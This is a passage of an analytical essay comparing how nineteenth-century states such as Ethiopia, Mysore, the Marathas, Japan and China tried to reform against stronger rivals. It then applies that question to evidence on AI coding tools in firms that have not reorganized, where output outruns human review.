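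The victory gave Ethiopia almost four decades to reform. Menelik appointed the first ministers in 1907 and opened a modern school. Haile Selassie, emperor from 1930, issued a constitution, hired Belgian officers to train his guard, and brought in Swedes to open a cadet school. The cadet school had been running for less than a year when Italy invaded in October 1935.

Most of the Ethiopian army still consisted of provincial levies. It had very few aircraft, almost no defence against Italian bombing, and no protection against mustard gas. Britain and France had restricted arms sales to both sides, which hurt Ethiopia much more because Italy made its own weapons. Addis Ababa fell in May 1936. The occupation lasted until 1941, when British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out.

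Deeper reform might not have prevented this. Ethiopia had used the rifles of the 1890s to beat a small Italian colonial expedition, but forty years later Italy returned with a different kind of army. Ethiopia was poor, and no plausible tax reform would have given it an air force to match Italy's. Charney's comparison fits this war better than Adwa, since the emperor was still struggling to build an army independent of the great lords when the war came.

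### The East India Company and its Indian rivals

In India the stronger rival was a corporation, the East India Company. London merchants founded it in 1600 to trade in Asia, and it had shareholders, directors and a royal charter. It kept soldiers to guard its trading posts, and in the 1750s it began using them to decide who ruled Bengal, one of India's richest provinces. In 1765, after the Company had won a major battle there, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

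The grant let the Company use Bengal's taxes to pay for an army and for Indian cloth, which it had been buying with silver shipped from Europe. By 1805 it had about 150,000 soldiers, most of them Indians trained in European drill under British officers. Rival states could recruit similar men and cast similar guns.

Mysore, in the south, did more than that. Haidar Ali, who took power there in 1761, and his son Tipu Sultan drilled infantry with French help and used iron-cased rockets that the British later copied. They also reduced the power of local chiefs, collected much of the land revenue through their own officials, and set up state workshops and trading posts. In 1780 their army destroyed a Company force at Pollilur. But Mysore's neighbours feared it, and in 1790 the Marathas and the state of Hyderabad joined the Company against it. Two years later Tipu gave up half his territory, agreed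 to a huge indemnity and handed over two sons as hostages until he paid. In 1799 the Company and Hyderabad stormed his capital and killed him. Mysore is the clearest Indian case of institutional reform that failed, and it failed largely because it fought almost alone.

The Marathas were a confederation of rulers in western and central India. In 1784 one of them, Mahadji Sindhia, hired a Savoyard officer, Benoît de Boigne, to build European-style battalions. De Boigne received land revenue to pay his men, which made the force reliable but put both the soldiers and their income in the hands of a foreigner. His French successor, Pierre Perron, took over both the troops and the revenue.

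When the Company went to war with Sindhia's heir in 1803, its governor-general offered to pay British officers to leave Maratha service, and many accepted. One of them guided the British storming party into the fortress of Aligarh. Perron surrendered within weeks of the war's start and retired with a fortune.

The troops he left behind fought well. At Assaye that September, Maratha infantry and gunners inflicted about 1,600 casualties on Arthur Wellesley's small army before they lost. The training had worked, but the command was weak because it relied on hired officers who could leave for better pay, and their employer had no body of local officers ready to replace them. Another Maratha ruler, Holkar, stayed out of the war until Sindhia was beaten, then fought on his own. The last Maratha war ended in 1818.

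Ranjit Singh, who ruled the Sikh kingdom in the Punjab until 1839, also hired veterans of Napoleon's army. He controlled them better than Sindhia's family had controlled Perron, and his foundries made artillery as good as the Company's. But the kingdom depended on him personally. After his death his family and ministers murdered one another, soldiers formed committees to bargain over pay, and the army more than doubled in size while the treasury emptied.

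When war with the Company came in 1845, most of the European officers had already gone, and their replacements were no more dependable. Both Sikh commanders seem to have wanted their army to lose, because its committees had become a threat to the court. At Ferozeshah the British were close to collapse when one of these commanders arrived with fresh troops and then withdrew. The Company annexed the Punjab in 1849. Japan was right to replace its foreign experts, but the Sikh case suggests that doing so only helps if the government and its new officers want the same thing.

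#### Credit and regular pay

The Company also had better credit than its rivals. It could borrow from Indian bankers, its own employees and investors in Britain, and it could move money between distant provinces. This let it pay its soldiers fairly regularly and promise them pensions. Soldiers in Indian armies often waited months for their wages, and sometimes mutinied or refused to march until they were paid.

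The East India Company's debts rose steeply in the wars around 1800, so borrowing alone doesn't explain what happened to Egypt. The terms of the loans and who the lenders were also mattered. Many of the Company's lenders were better off if it won, because it could repay them with taxes from new territory. Egypt's lenders could turn to foreign governments that had navies and aims of their own.

Some Indian rulers lost control in a way much closer to Egypt's. They entered what the British called subsidiary alliances, paying the Company to station troops in their territory for their protection. In 1798 Hyderabad accepted these troops and disbanded its own force of some 14,000 men under French officers. Two years later it covered the cost by ceding the districts it had won from Mysore. Awadh, in the north, gave up about half its territory in 1801 on similar terms. These rulers acquired modern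 armies quickly and without internal reform, but the armies took orders from the Company.

#### A company that became a government

The East India Company is relevant to the gap in premise 1, which is that governments seldom have a competitor on their own territory. The Company became such a competitor partly by taking over tax collection, a government function, under the emperor's formal authority. For years it left much of the old administration in place and ruled in his name. It could do this because it had already won battles and had the Royal Navy behind it, so the case is weak evidence about firms that have no soldiers.

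The British state was strong enough to control the East India Company, which Indian states had faced in war, because Parliament could change the Company's charter. When the Company ran short of money in 1772, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate it. Parliament gave ministers a board to supervise the Company's Indian government in 1784, ended its trading privileges by 1833, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a rebellion by its Indian soldiers.

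### Depth of reform and result

The table sorts the main cases by how far each state had changed its institutions by the time it faced its decisive test. The grades are rough, especially for the Ottomans, who reformed some things thoroughly and others hardly at all.

| Case | Depth of reform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1805–82 | Deep in army, taxes and industry, though later rulers dropped much of it | Foreign financial control from 1876, British occupation in 1882 |
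| Mysore, 1761–99 | Deep in army and revenue | Conquered in 1799 |
| Ottoman Empire, 1826–1922 | Considerable but uneven | Creditors controlled some revenue from 1881; the empire lost most of its territory and ended in 1922 |
| Siam, 1868–1910 | Considerable in administration, army reform later | Independent, with large losses of territory |
| Sikh kingdom, 1799–1849 | Deep in the army, shallow in government | Annexed in 1849 |
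| Marathas, 1784–1818 | Mostly limited to the army | Defeated in 1803–05 and 1817–18 |
| Ethiopia, 1889–1936 | Slight before 1896, modest afterwards | Beat Italy in 1896, conquered in 1936, independent again in 1941 |

In these cases, depth of reform had little relation to survival. They were chosen because they don't fit the simple lesson, so they aren't evidence that the two were unrelated in general. They do rule out that lesson, since deep reform did not save Egypt or Mysore, and Ethiopia survived its first test without it.

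Much of the difference in outcomes came from outside the reforming state. Siam had two rivals who blocked each other, while Mysore's neighbours joined its strongest enemy. Italy sent a small army against Ethiopia in 1896 and a far larger one in 1935. Reform still improved a state's chances, but how much it needed depended on the rival it faced and on who else had an interest in the outcome.

This weakens premise 2 if the premise means that tools alone always fail. Tools can be enough against a distant or half-committed rival, and the few decades they gain are useful to a government that needs time to reform. The danger is that the rival also keeps improving. Ethiopia's leaders used some of their forty years to begin rebuilding the state, but their first cadets were still in training when the Italians invaded.

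## Which conditions predicted successful reform

Deep reform didn't save Egypt or Mysore, so the reasons governments reform need to be separated from the reasons states survive. Most scholars who compare these countries try to explain reform by past success, uncertainty about new technology, rivalry among the great powers, or the size of a state's territory. The broadest evidence on survival comes from statistics on which countries European powers colonized.

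### Past success and divided elites

People find it hard to give up a way of governing that has worked for a long time, and Haym and Motin base their explanation of China and Japan on this. They use the term "embeddedness" for how firmly the beliefs and interests of leaders and elites hold old practices in place, and they expect it to grow the longer a state has spent at the top. China had been the strongest state in Asia for centuries, so its officials had good reason to trust its methods, and many owed their careers to them. Japan had counted for little in international politics since 1600, so its leaders had less past success to defend.

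Haym and Motin argue that quick reform requires the few people who make foreign and defence policy to accept that the old methods are failing. It also requires elite cohesion, meaning that the officials and officers who carry out policy agree with the policymakers and with one another. If either condition is missing, Haym and Motin expect weak reform, no reform or the collapse of the state.

By one account, every East Asian government should have known by 1860 that it had to compete with European powers. Japan's government was reorganizing itself within ten years, while China's court attempted nothing comparable until 1898. In the 1860s most Chinese conservatives thought China could beat the Europeans if it really wanted to. Neighbouring states still sent tribute, which made this easier to believe. After 1901 the court wanted deep reform, but many provincial officials didn't, and the dynasty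 fell.

Haym and Motin suggest the Soviet Union as a later example. Its economy fell further behind the West from the 1960s, but its leaders made no major reforms until after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. In August 1991 senior officials, including the vice president and the defence minister, took part in a coup against him.

Embeddedness explains Japan's earlier reform better than resources or exposure to attack do. China had more people, wealth and soldiers than Japan, and it was more exposed because it shared land borders with European empires while the sea protected Japan. If either factor had been decisive, China would have reformed first.

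But the theory is easy to apply circularly. Haym and Motin infer embeddedness from resistance to new practices, which is also what they want embeddedness to explain. They avoid this only when they rely on a state's earlier rank, which a historian can establish without knowing anything about its reforms.

Korea's slow reform is hard to explain by its earlier rank. It had ranked below China for centuries, so its leaders should have been eager to reform, but they moved slowly and Japan annexed the country in 1910. Haym and Motin limit their theory to great powers and states large enough to become great powers. They reason that a weaker state may see little point in costly reforms that still wouldn't make it safe. Their reasoning is plausible, but the limit leaves very few states on which to test the theory. The theory also can't explain why Satsuma kept up its reforms while senior samurai in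 Mito reversed their domain's, since both domains belonged to the same weak country, Japan.

Elite cohesion is even harder to measure in advance, because reformers can create it as they go. In April 1868 Japan's new leaders staged the Charter Oath, a ceremony they had carefully planned so that it tied lords and court nobles to the emperor's will and gave more power to Okubo and his allies. By 1878 the remaining leaders agreed partly because Saigo and others who disagreed had left the government. A historian looking at that year's government might conclude that elite cohesion had made reform possible, even though much of that cohesion came from the struggle over reform. Haym and Motin think it is close to impossible to separate the effects of leaders' beliefs from those of elite cohesion, because embeddedness influences both.

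### Uncertainty about whether reform will pay

A government willing to copy a rival still has to know what is worth copying. Haym and Motin point out that for a long time Indian states dealt only with small European trading posts, which gave rulers no reason to think Europeans knew a better way to run an empire.

Iyigun and Rubin (2017) treat this kind of uncertainty as the main obstacle to reform in *The Ideological Roots of Institutional Change*. They leave powerful opponents of reform out of their model because other economists had already studied them. Instead, they examine whether a ruler who would gain from better institutions might still refuse to build them.

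In the model, a society's productivity *A* depends on its technology *G*, its ideology *D* and its institutions *I*:

A = [aG^r + bD^r + (1 − a − b)I^r]^(1/r), where r < 1

Ideology here means the shared beliefs people use to interpret the world. The weights *a* and *b* set how much each factor matters, and *r* sets how easily one can make up for another. Since *r* is below 1, an improvement in institutions is worth more when technology and beliefs have improved too.

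New technology is risky in the model, partly because nobody knows how well it will fit existing beliefs and institutions. It turns out either better or worse than its average by an amount *g*. Parents can pass on their own beliefs or pay for an education that helps their children judge the new conditions for themselves. A ruler who wants long-term tax revenue decides how much to invest in institutions.

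An increase in *g* can stop change even if average income under the new arrangements stays the same. Suppose a family is sure to earn 9 under the old arrangements and has an equal chance of earning 15 or 5 under new ones. The new arrangements pay 10 on average, but a cautious family may well prefer the certain 9. If most families keep their old beliefs, the ruler gains less from new institutions, and without new institutions families have less reason to educate their children differently. Iyigun and Rubin call this a catch-22. Their argument implies that people may cling to tradition most when technology is changing fastest, and that they will accept reform once its benefits clearly outweigh the risk.

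The timing of reform in China fits this well. Iyigun and Rubin describe the Tongzhi Restoration, the court's attempt to recover after the rebellions of the mid-nineteenth century, as a conservative revival in response to foreign innovations. Chinese interest in deep reform grew after Japan's victory over China in 1895 showed what such reform could do. Iyigun and Rubin find similar traditionalist goals in three major reform movements under Japan's shoguns and in Ottoman reform movements of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

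Meiji Japan is harder to explain. When its leaders abolished the domains in 1871, no Asian state had yet reformed along Western lines and become a great power. Chinese and Japanese officials faced the same steamships at about the same time, so uncertainty about the technology can't explain why only the Japanese government acted. Muhammad Ali had even less precedent than Japan's leaders when he began conscripting Egyptian peasants in 1822.

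These rulers may have acted because they didn't think the old arrangements were safe. The family in the example can count on its 9 only if nobody attacks. After Western ships bombarded Choshu, its leaders had good reason to think that changing nothing was also risky. Uncertainty should therefore delay reform most where the threat still seems distant.

A later version of the theory again includes opponents of reform. In *A Theory of Cultural Revivals*, Iyigun, Rubin and Seror argue that new institutions won't make an economy more efficient unless culture changes with them. Elites who benefit from the traditional economy can encourage values that suit it, which can cancel out the effect of the new institutions. Iyigun and colleagues apply the idea to the American South under racial segregation and to Turkey's Gülen Movement, a religious network. This version is closer to Haym and Motin's, since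 in both a reform can fail after the government has adopted it.

### Rivalry among many powers

Governments sometimes block a technology they know to be useful because it threatens businesses whose support they need. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that foreign competition gives governments more to lose by doing this. Most countries get most of their new technology from abroad, so their governments can do a lot to speed up or slow down its adoption.

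In Milner and Solstad's formal model, established firms reward the government for blocking a new technology, and consumers reward it for supporting the technology. The country may later get into a dispute with a foreign state, and adopting more technology improves its chances of winning. They measure the competitiveness of the international system as *p*/γ, where *p* is the probability of a dispute and γ is how widely countries differ in strength. A little more technology is more likely to change the result when γ is small, because opponents are then closer in strength. The government therefore supports technology more as *p*/γ rises, and firms have less reason to resist, since they also suffer if the country loses.

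To test this, Milner and Solstad collected data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how concentrated power was each year with a standard index:

concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here *n* is the number of states and πᵢ is state *i*'s share of the world's power resources, averaged over six measures such as population, military spending and energy use. The index is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. When the index was at its average of 0.28, countries' per-person use of these technologies grew about 4.3 percent a year. When it was at 0.24, one standard deviation lower, use grew about 5.6 percent a year. Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption.

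The main test uses more than 80,000 observations, but this number overstates the evidence because the index has only one value per year for the whole world. The index also moves slowly and has its largest peaks after major wars, so the data contain only a few large swings in concentration. Slow adoption after a great war could also be due to the destruction the war caused. Milner and Solstad control for whether a country was at war the year before, but this wouldn't capture damage that took ten years to repair.

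The paper tries to explain worldwide waves of technology adoption and explicitly leaves open why some countries adopt faster than others. China and Japan faced the same distribution of power in the same decades, so the theory can't account for the difference between them. It is also more about adopting tools than reforming institutions, and a country can build railways without changing its tax system. The Janissaries blocked army reform for generations, which shows how long domestic resistance can hold out against foreign competition.

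### The size of a state and the direction of its threats

Koyama and colleagues argue that the same foreign pressure can unite a small country and break up a large one. They developed a model to explain why Japan centralized in the late nineteenth century while China, which had been centralized for much of its history, fragmented.

The model treats a territory as a line of length *L*, with taxpayers spread evenly along it. A foreign threat arrives at one end or both. It does damage Λ at the border, and the damage falls by α per unit of distance inland, so the damage at distance *t* is Λ − αt until it reaches zero.

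A government chooses a base on the line and builds state capacity *M* there, including soldiers, forts and officials. Capacity also falls by β per unit of distance, so at distance *t* from the base it is M − βt. The government stops an invasion at the first point where its capacity at least equals the remaining damage, and everyone behind that point is safe. If the unprotected stretch is longer than δ, people revolt and the government falls.

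Building capacity M costs a government m₀ + θM². The first term is a fixed cost that the government pays if it builds any capacity. The second term quadruples when capacity doubles.

If only one border is under serious threat, the government puts its base at distance δ from that border and needs a capacity of Λ − αδ, however long the territory is. One government then does better than two, because it can spend taxes from the whole territory on the one dangerous border. Koyama and colleagues think this explains why the Chinese state, which for centuries mainly feared nomads from the northern steppe, had its capital and more of its county governments in the north, although the south was more densely populated.

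Threats at both ends change the result. Suppose each threat is 2, α and β are both 1, and δ is 0.1. An invader who has advanced 0.1 from the border can still do 1.9 in damage, and somebody has to stop the invasion there.

If two governments divide the territory, each can put its base exactly at that point on its own side and needs a capacity of 1.9. The length of the territory makes no difference, because neither government defends the far end.

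A single government has to stop both invasions, so it does best with a base in the middle. It is then L/2 − 0.1 away from each point it must hold, and its capacity falls by that amount on the way. It therefore needs:

M = 1.9 + (L/2 − 0.1) = 1.8 + L/2

This gives 2.3 for a territory of length 1 and 3.8 for one of length 4. The general formula for equal threats is M = Λ + βL/2 − (α + β)δ.

| Length of territory | Governments | Capacity each needs | Total cost |
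|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 2.3 | m₀ + 5.29θ |
| 1 | Two | 1.9 | 2m₀ + 7.22θ |
| 4 | One | 3.8 | m₀ + 14.44θ |
| 4 | Two | 1.9 | 2m₀ + 7.22θ |

In the short territory, one government is always cheaper, because it pays the fixed cost once and spends less on capacity. In the long one, two governments are cheaper as long as m₀ is less than 7.22θ. If the fixed cost is close to zero, two governments become cheaper at a length of about 1.8. A higher fixed cost increases that length.

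A longer territory also has more taxpayers, so smaller is not always better. Leaving out the fixed cost, a single government spends 8.41θ per unit of length in a territory of length 0.5, 5.29θ at length 1, 3.61θ at length 4 and 6.48θ at length 18. The smallest states may be unable to afford their own defence even if they unite, and the largest pay heavily for staying united. States in between have the best prospects. Koyama and colleagues put Japan in this middle group and class Korea, Vietnam and Sulu, a sultanate in what is now the Philippines, as too small.

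#### Why a large divided state may put off reform

Koyama and colleagues then add the decision to reform, meaning to adopt policies such as surveying land, suppressing bandits and breaking up local interest groups. These policies raise taxable income but make enemies. They assume that a government can push them through only if it has some capacity everywhere in its territory.

A single government that defends two borders already reaches its whole territory. In the example where the territory has length 4, its capacity of 3.8 extends well past both ends, so it can reform at no extra cost. Two governments with a capacity of 1.9 each reach only 2 units inland from their borders. In a territory of length 6, this leaves a stretch of 2 in the middle that neither really governs. To cover it, each would have to move its base inland and raise its capacity to 2.4, which would raise its variable cost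 by about 60 percent, from 3.61θ to 5.76θ. Reform would have to bring in enough extra tax to pay for this increase.

Reform cost more in a country of China's size, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the benefits would cover the cost. Chinese officials could therefore doubt that reform was worthwhile without being unusually proud or ignorant. This is where Koyama and colleagues differ most from Haym and Motin, who trace the same reluctance to centuries of success.

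Some of the history fits the model closely. In 1874 senior Chinese officials argued over whether to prioritise defending the coast or the inland frontier, where Russia was advancing. The court gave two provincial governors-general responsibility for defending the coast but kept the final say over all important matters. A possible reason for this caution, according to the model, is that each new authority makes the common defence harder to finance, since an inland authority would be safe behind the coastal one and could refuse to help pay for the coast's defence.

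Koyama and colleagues also give their own numerical example, in which Japan has a length of 2 and China has a length of 18, after its eighteen provinces. Two Japanese governments fail once the threats on both sides exceed 1.6, while a single one survives threats of up to 6.8. China begins with a threat of 20 in the north and none in the south. When the southern threat rises just above 1.6, a single Chinese government would have to spend more than 600 to hold both borders, from a revenue of 180. They chose these numbers to illustrate the argument clearly, and none are measurements of either country.

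They find the same pattern in the ninth century. Viking raids helped unite England, which was small and divided. On the continent, the large Carolingian empire faced Vikings, Magyars and Muslim forces from different directions, and it broke up as its rulers let local nobles take over defence.

#### Where the model does not fit

Siam is a difficult case for the model because the rivalry between Britain and France helped the country survive. The model treats threats as separate forces that a state must hold off, so a second serious threat never helps the state. It also leaves out rivals who join together against a state, as Mysore's neighbours did.

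Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that the model explains why leaders made their choices but doesn't predict how those choices turned out. It assumes a government with enough capacity will succeed at reform. Egypt under Muhammad Ali was centralized and reformed deeply, but a stronger power still forced it to give up much of what it had gained.

Size may also have mattered for reasons outside the model. Japanese reformers could study European states of roughly similar size, but no Western country was nearly as populous as China. In 1850 Jiangsu province alone had 44 million people, while the United States had 23 million. But a large country is also hard to conquer completely, which helped China and the Soviet Union in the Second World War.

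### Which countries Europeans colonized

The theories of China and Japan were designed to explain a known contrast. *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) instead looked for patterns across most of the non-European world. It found that Western European powers were less likely to colonize societies with long histories of agriculture and statehood and with more advanced technology in 1500. When they did colonize such societies, they tended to do so later.

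The detailed figures here come from Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein's *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, an earlier version of the study. It covers 111 countries, which have about 95 percent of the world's population outside Europe. Western European powers colonized 92 of them between the 1460s and the 1930s.

The researchers used three measures of early development. One scores how far a state governed the area between the years 1 and 1500, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another scores technology in 1500, including writing, ploughs, firearms and steel, on the same scale. The third is the number of years since people there came to rely on farming. The averages differ a lot between groups:

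| Measure | Colonized before 1842 | Colonized in 1842 or later | Never colonized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early statehood | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Technology in 1500 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Years of farming | about 3,050 | about 4,090 | about 6,960 |

These averages could simply reflect geography, since many of the old agricultural states were far from Western Europe by sea. Ertan and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. They controlled for distance by sea and land, latitude and malaria.

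When the researchers added measures of early development one at a time, a country one standard deviation higher in early statehood had about half the odds of colonization. The same difference in technology went with odds about 45 percent lower, and in years of farming, almost 60 percent lower. The estimates for statehood and technology are fairly uncertain and pass only a loose test of statistical significance. The three measures also overlap so much that only farming remained significant when the researchers included all of them. It is safer to conclude that early development as a whole mattered than to say which part did.

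Countries that developed earlier also tended to be colonized later. Among the countries that Europeans colonized, those that scored one standard deviation higher on any of the three measures of early development were colonized roughly 40 to 60 years later on average.

Geography and disease accounted for more of the pattern than early development did. A model that included geography and disease but not early development scored 0.51 on a rough measure of fit, where 1 is perfect. A model that included early development but not the other two scored 0.25, and a model with all three scored 0.56. But in the published article, the results for geography and disease depend more on which countries the sample includes.

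The study's use of "colonized" is questionable in some cases. Nine of the 19 countries it doesn't count as colonized had lost their independence to another country. Russia had ruled seven of them, including Kazakhstan and Georgia, and Japan had ruled South Korea and Taiwan. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay note that the study doesn't count China or Thailand as colonized either, although both lost territory. It does count Ethiopia, because Italy occupied it for five years. Ertan and colleagues got similar results when they left out the former Soviet countries or treated Ethiopia differently, so the general pattern doesn't depend on those choices.

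In these results, long experience of statehood was associated with survival, while Haym and Motin think long success made reform harder. Both can be true, because an old state like China might be slow to change and still be too large and well organized for a foreign power to take over completely. An institution can therefore last a long time without reforming, so its survival isn't good evidence that it has adapted.

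The study is less useful for comparing states that were all fairly advanced in 1500, because much of the contrast comes from places where Europeans with steel and firearms met people who had neither. India and Egypt had old states, ploughs and access to most European technologies, yet Britain took control of both. Nineteenth-century governments also could not change how long a history their countries had, so the statistics are better evidence of inherited advantages than of which policies worked.

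### Few cases and known results

Historians have proposed many conditions for successful reform, but they have only about a dozen well-documented states to compare. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations never occurred and several explanations will fit the ones that did. China was much larger than Japan and had been dominant for much longer, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. Adding the Ottoman Empire to the comparison doesn't help, because it was also large and had also been dominant.

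Knowing the result also affects what researchers look for. Those who know that Japan succeeded can easily find cohesion among its leaders and treat their quarrels as minor. If Saigo had won in 1877, the same quarrels might now be the standard explanation for why Japan failed. Elman's warning that the war of 1894–95 distorted the history of the arsenals applies here too.

The third problem is that the same cause may produce both reform and survival. A rich, compact country far from Europe could more easily afford new schools and was also harder to conquer. Reform and survival would then be correlated even if reform contributed nothing to survival. Japan had several of these advantages, so they may explain part of what people attribute to Meiji policy.

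Some comparisons avoid part of this problem. Japan's 260 or so domains shared a language, a political system and a foreign threat. A researcher could record each domain's debts, size and leading officials in 1850 before checking which had reformed by 1868. The evidence for a cause is also stronger if records show how it worked step by step, as the Fuzhou yard's accounts do, and if the same steps appear in countries that had little contact with one another.

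### The conditions with the best support

By this standard, four conditions have the best support. Premise 3, that institutions can restructure in time, is most plausible where all four are present.

1. The government had a steady income that it controlled. China's shipyards, the Ottoman army and Egypt's whole administration ran into trouble when money was short or had already gone to somebody else, while Japan's land tax paid for much of what followed. An observer could have checked this condition at the time, without knowing how things would turn out. The colonization statistics are also consistent with it, though they measure early statehood rather than revenue.

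2. Reformers could overcome the people who stood to lose. Japan's leaders combined force with new posts for part of the old elite, Mahmud II relied on force, and Chulalongkorn waited for many of his opponents to retire or die. China's reformers of 1898 could do none of these things. This condition is more useful than elite cohesion because people can see who commands the troops and the money before a reform begins.

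3. The government had time to finish before the next serious attack. Japan had about 25 years without a war against another state, while the Ottomans and Ethiopians had to fight before their new forces were ready. Nobody can know in advance how much time will be enough, but starting early improves the chances whatever the answer is.

4. Foreign powers held one another back, or at least didn't unite against the reforming state. This helped Siam, and its absence ruined Mysore. It has more to do with survival than with reform, and a government can influence it only a little.

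There is weaker evidence that a clear demonstration that the old methods have failed predicts successful reform. European powers had beaten China several times, but its court attempted deep reform only after losing to Japan. That defeat may have been more persuasive because Japan was a neighbour that Chinese officials had long looked down on and had recently faced the same problem. Japan's compact size and history of weakness probably also helped it reform, but their effects are hard to separate from each other and from the effect of its distance from Europe.

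## What AI tools achieve in organizations that do not change

Premise 2, that tools alone will not meet the pressure, is easier to test with AI than it was with imported weapons in the nineteenth century. Governments then often learned how much such weapons could do for an unreformed state only when someone attacked. Many organizations have now bought AI tools and changed little else, and researchers can measure their output.

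Most of the evidence is about complementary changes, the changes in organization or skills without which a new technology yields little. Economists developed the idea by studying older technologies, especially the electric motor.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity, the economist Paul David pointed out that electricity had also done little at first. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*.

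A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was in use. Many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the engine with a large motor. This saved some fuel but did not change the building or the work.

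The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and repair one machine without stopping the others. But this required new factories and people who knew how to design them, and many owners waited until their old plant wore out. Electricity didn't supply half of American factory power until about 1920. David calculated that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

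Sceptics replied that electrification and computerization have little in common. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David defended the comparison and argued that a new technology raises measured productivity only after supporting innovations are in place. Electricity also became cheaper over those decades, so some owners may have been waiting for lower prices more than for better layouts.

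In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain why productivity may even seem to fall at first. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a week, and their firm assigns 10 of them to redesign the work. Output drops to 90, so official statistics record a 10 percent fall in productivity. The new procedures are an asset, much like a machine, but national accounts mostly leave them out. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Productivity then seems to jump by a third, partly because the earlier figure of 90 left out the value of the redesign work. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J.

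Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US productivity for hidden investments of this kind in research, software and computer hardware, and their measure was 15.9 percent above the official one at the end of 2017. The effect of AI was still small then, but growing.

The J-curve is a good reason not to judge AI by its first results, but firms can also use it to excuse a bad purchase, because money spent on a useless tool produces the same dip.

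Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes a related argument about whole countries. Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology than on dominating a few new industries, the explanation many scholars give. A general-purpose technology keeps improving and has uses almost everywhere. Spreading one takes decades and favours countries that train large numbers of ordinary engineers. Ding's most telling historical case is Japan, which led the world in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s. Many people expected it to overtake the United States. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a review of Ding's later book, he argues that it didn't because American employers put computers to use more widely and had more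 software engineers to help them.

Japan's economy had other troubles in the 1990s, including the collapse of its property and stock prices, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of computers. Ding's argument also supports only part of premise 2, because an organization can train its staff without changing who makes the decisions. And AI may supply some of the missing skills, which an electric motor could not.

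### When only one step gets faster

Suppose an office spends 60 percent of its time on each case drafting a decision and 40 percent reviewing it. An AI tool makes drafting ten times faster and leaves review alone. The time per case, as a share of what it was, becomes:

0.40 + 0.60/10 = 0.46

Each case takes 46% of the original time, so the office handles a case about 2.2 times faster. If drafting took no time, the office would still be only 2.5 times faster. If the office instead kept its current drafting time and reorganized review to take half as long, each case would take 26% of the original time, and the office would be 3.8 times faster.

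This assumes the same people draft and review, so they can start the next case as soon as they finish one. If the reviewers are separate staff who were already busy all day, the office completes no more cases than before, and the drafts pile up. To complete more, it would have to move some drafters into review or let some cases through with less checking. Both change who does what, so even this small office can't get the full benefit just by adopting the tool.

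### What programmers write and what they release

Software is a good place to look for this effect because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

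Developers who used every available kind of AI tool made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but released only 30 percent more software. One kind of tool, AI agents that work alongside the developer, raised the number of lines of code by 741 percent but the number of releases by only 20 percent.

Comparing 180 percent with 30 percent slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, the gain in commits was about 140 percent, still far more than 30 percent.

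Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to people, who still have to review the code, test it and prepare it for release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In a simple version with equal weights, final output *Y* depends on AI-assisted work *A* and human work *H*:

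Y = [½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

If both start at 1 and only *A* doubles, output rises by 21 percent. If *A* rises tenfold, output rises by 26 percent, which is the limit while *H* stays the same. Under these assumptions, early improvements in AI tools bring most of the possible gain, and later ones add almost nothing until the human part changes.

Even the extra releases may not have been worth much. The number of new apps grew in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where the results could be better.

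Demirer advises managers to make teams smaller and move people to the later stages. This advice to reorganize is based on measurements of organizations that mostly had not reorganized.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) it accepted per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

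The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026. The typical request was also larger. Longer hours explained only a small part of the increase.

It is less clear how much of this increase was due to AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, AI use accounted for an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest came in early 2026, for everyone at once. Better models or something else at the company might have caused it.

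The strain appeared in code review. The company had about three times as many pull requests as before but only one and a half times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. In response, the company handed much of the checking to AI, which reviewed 84 percent of pull requests, up from 19 percent. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent.

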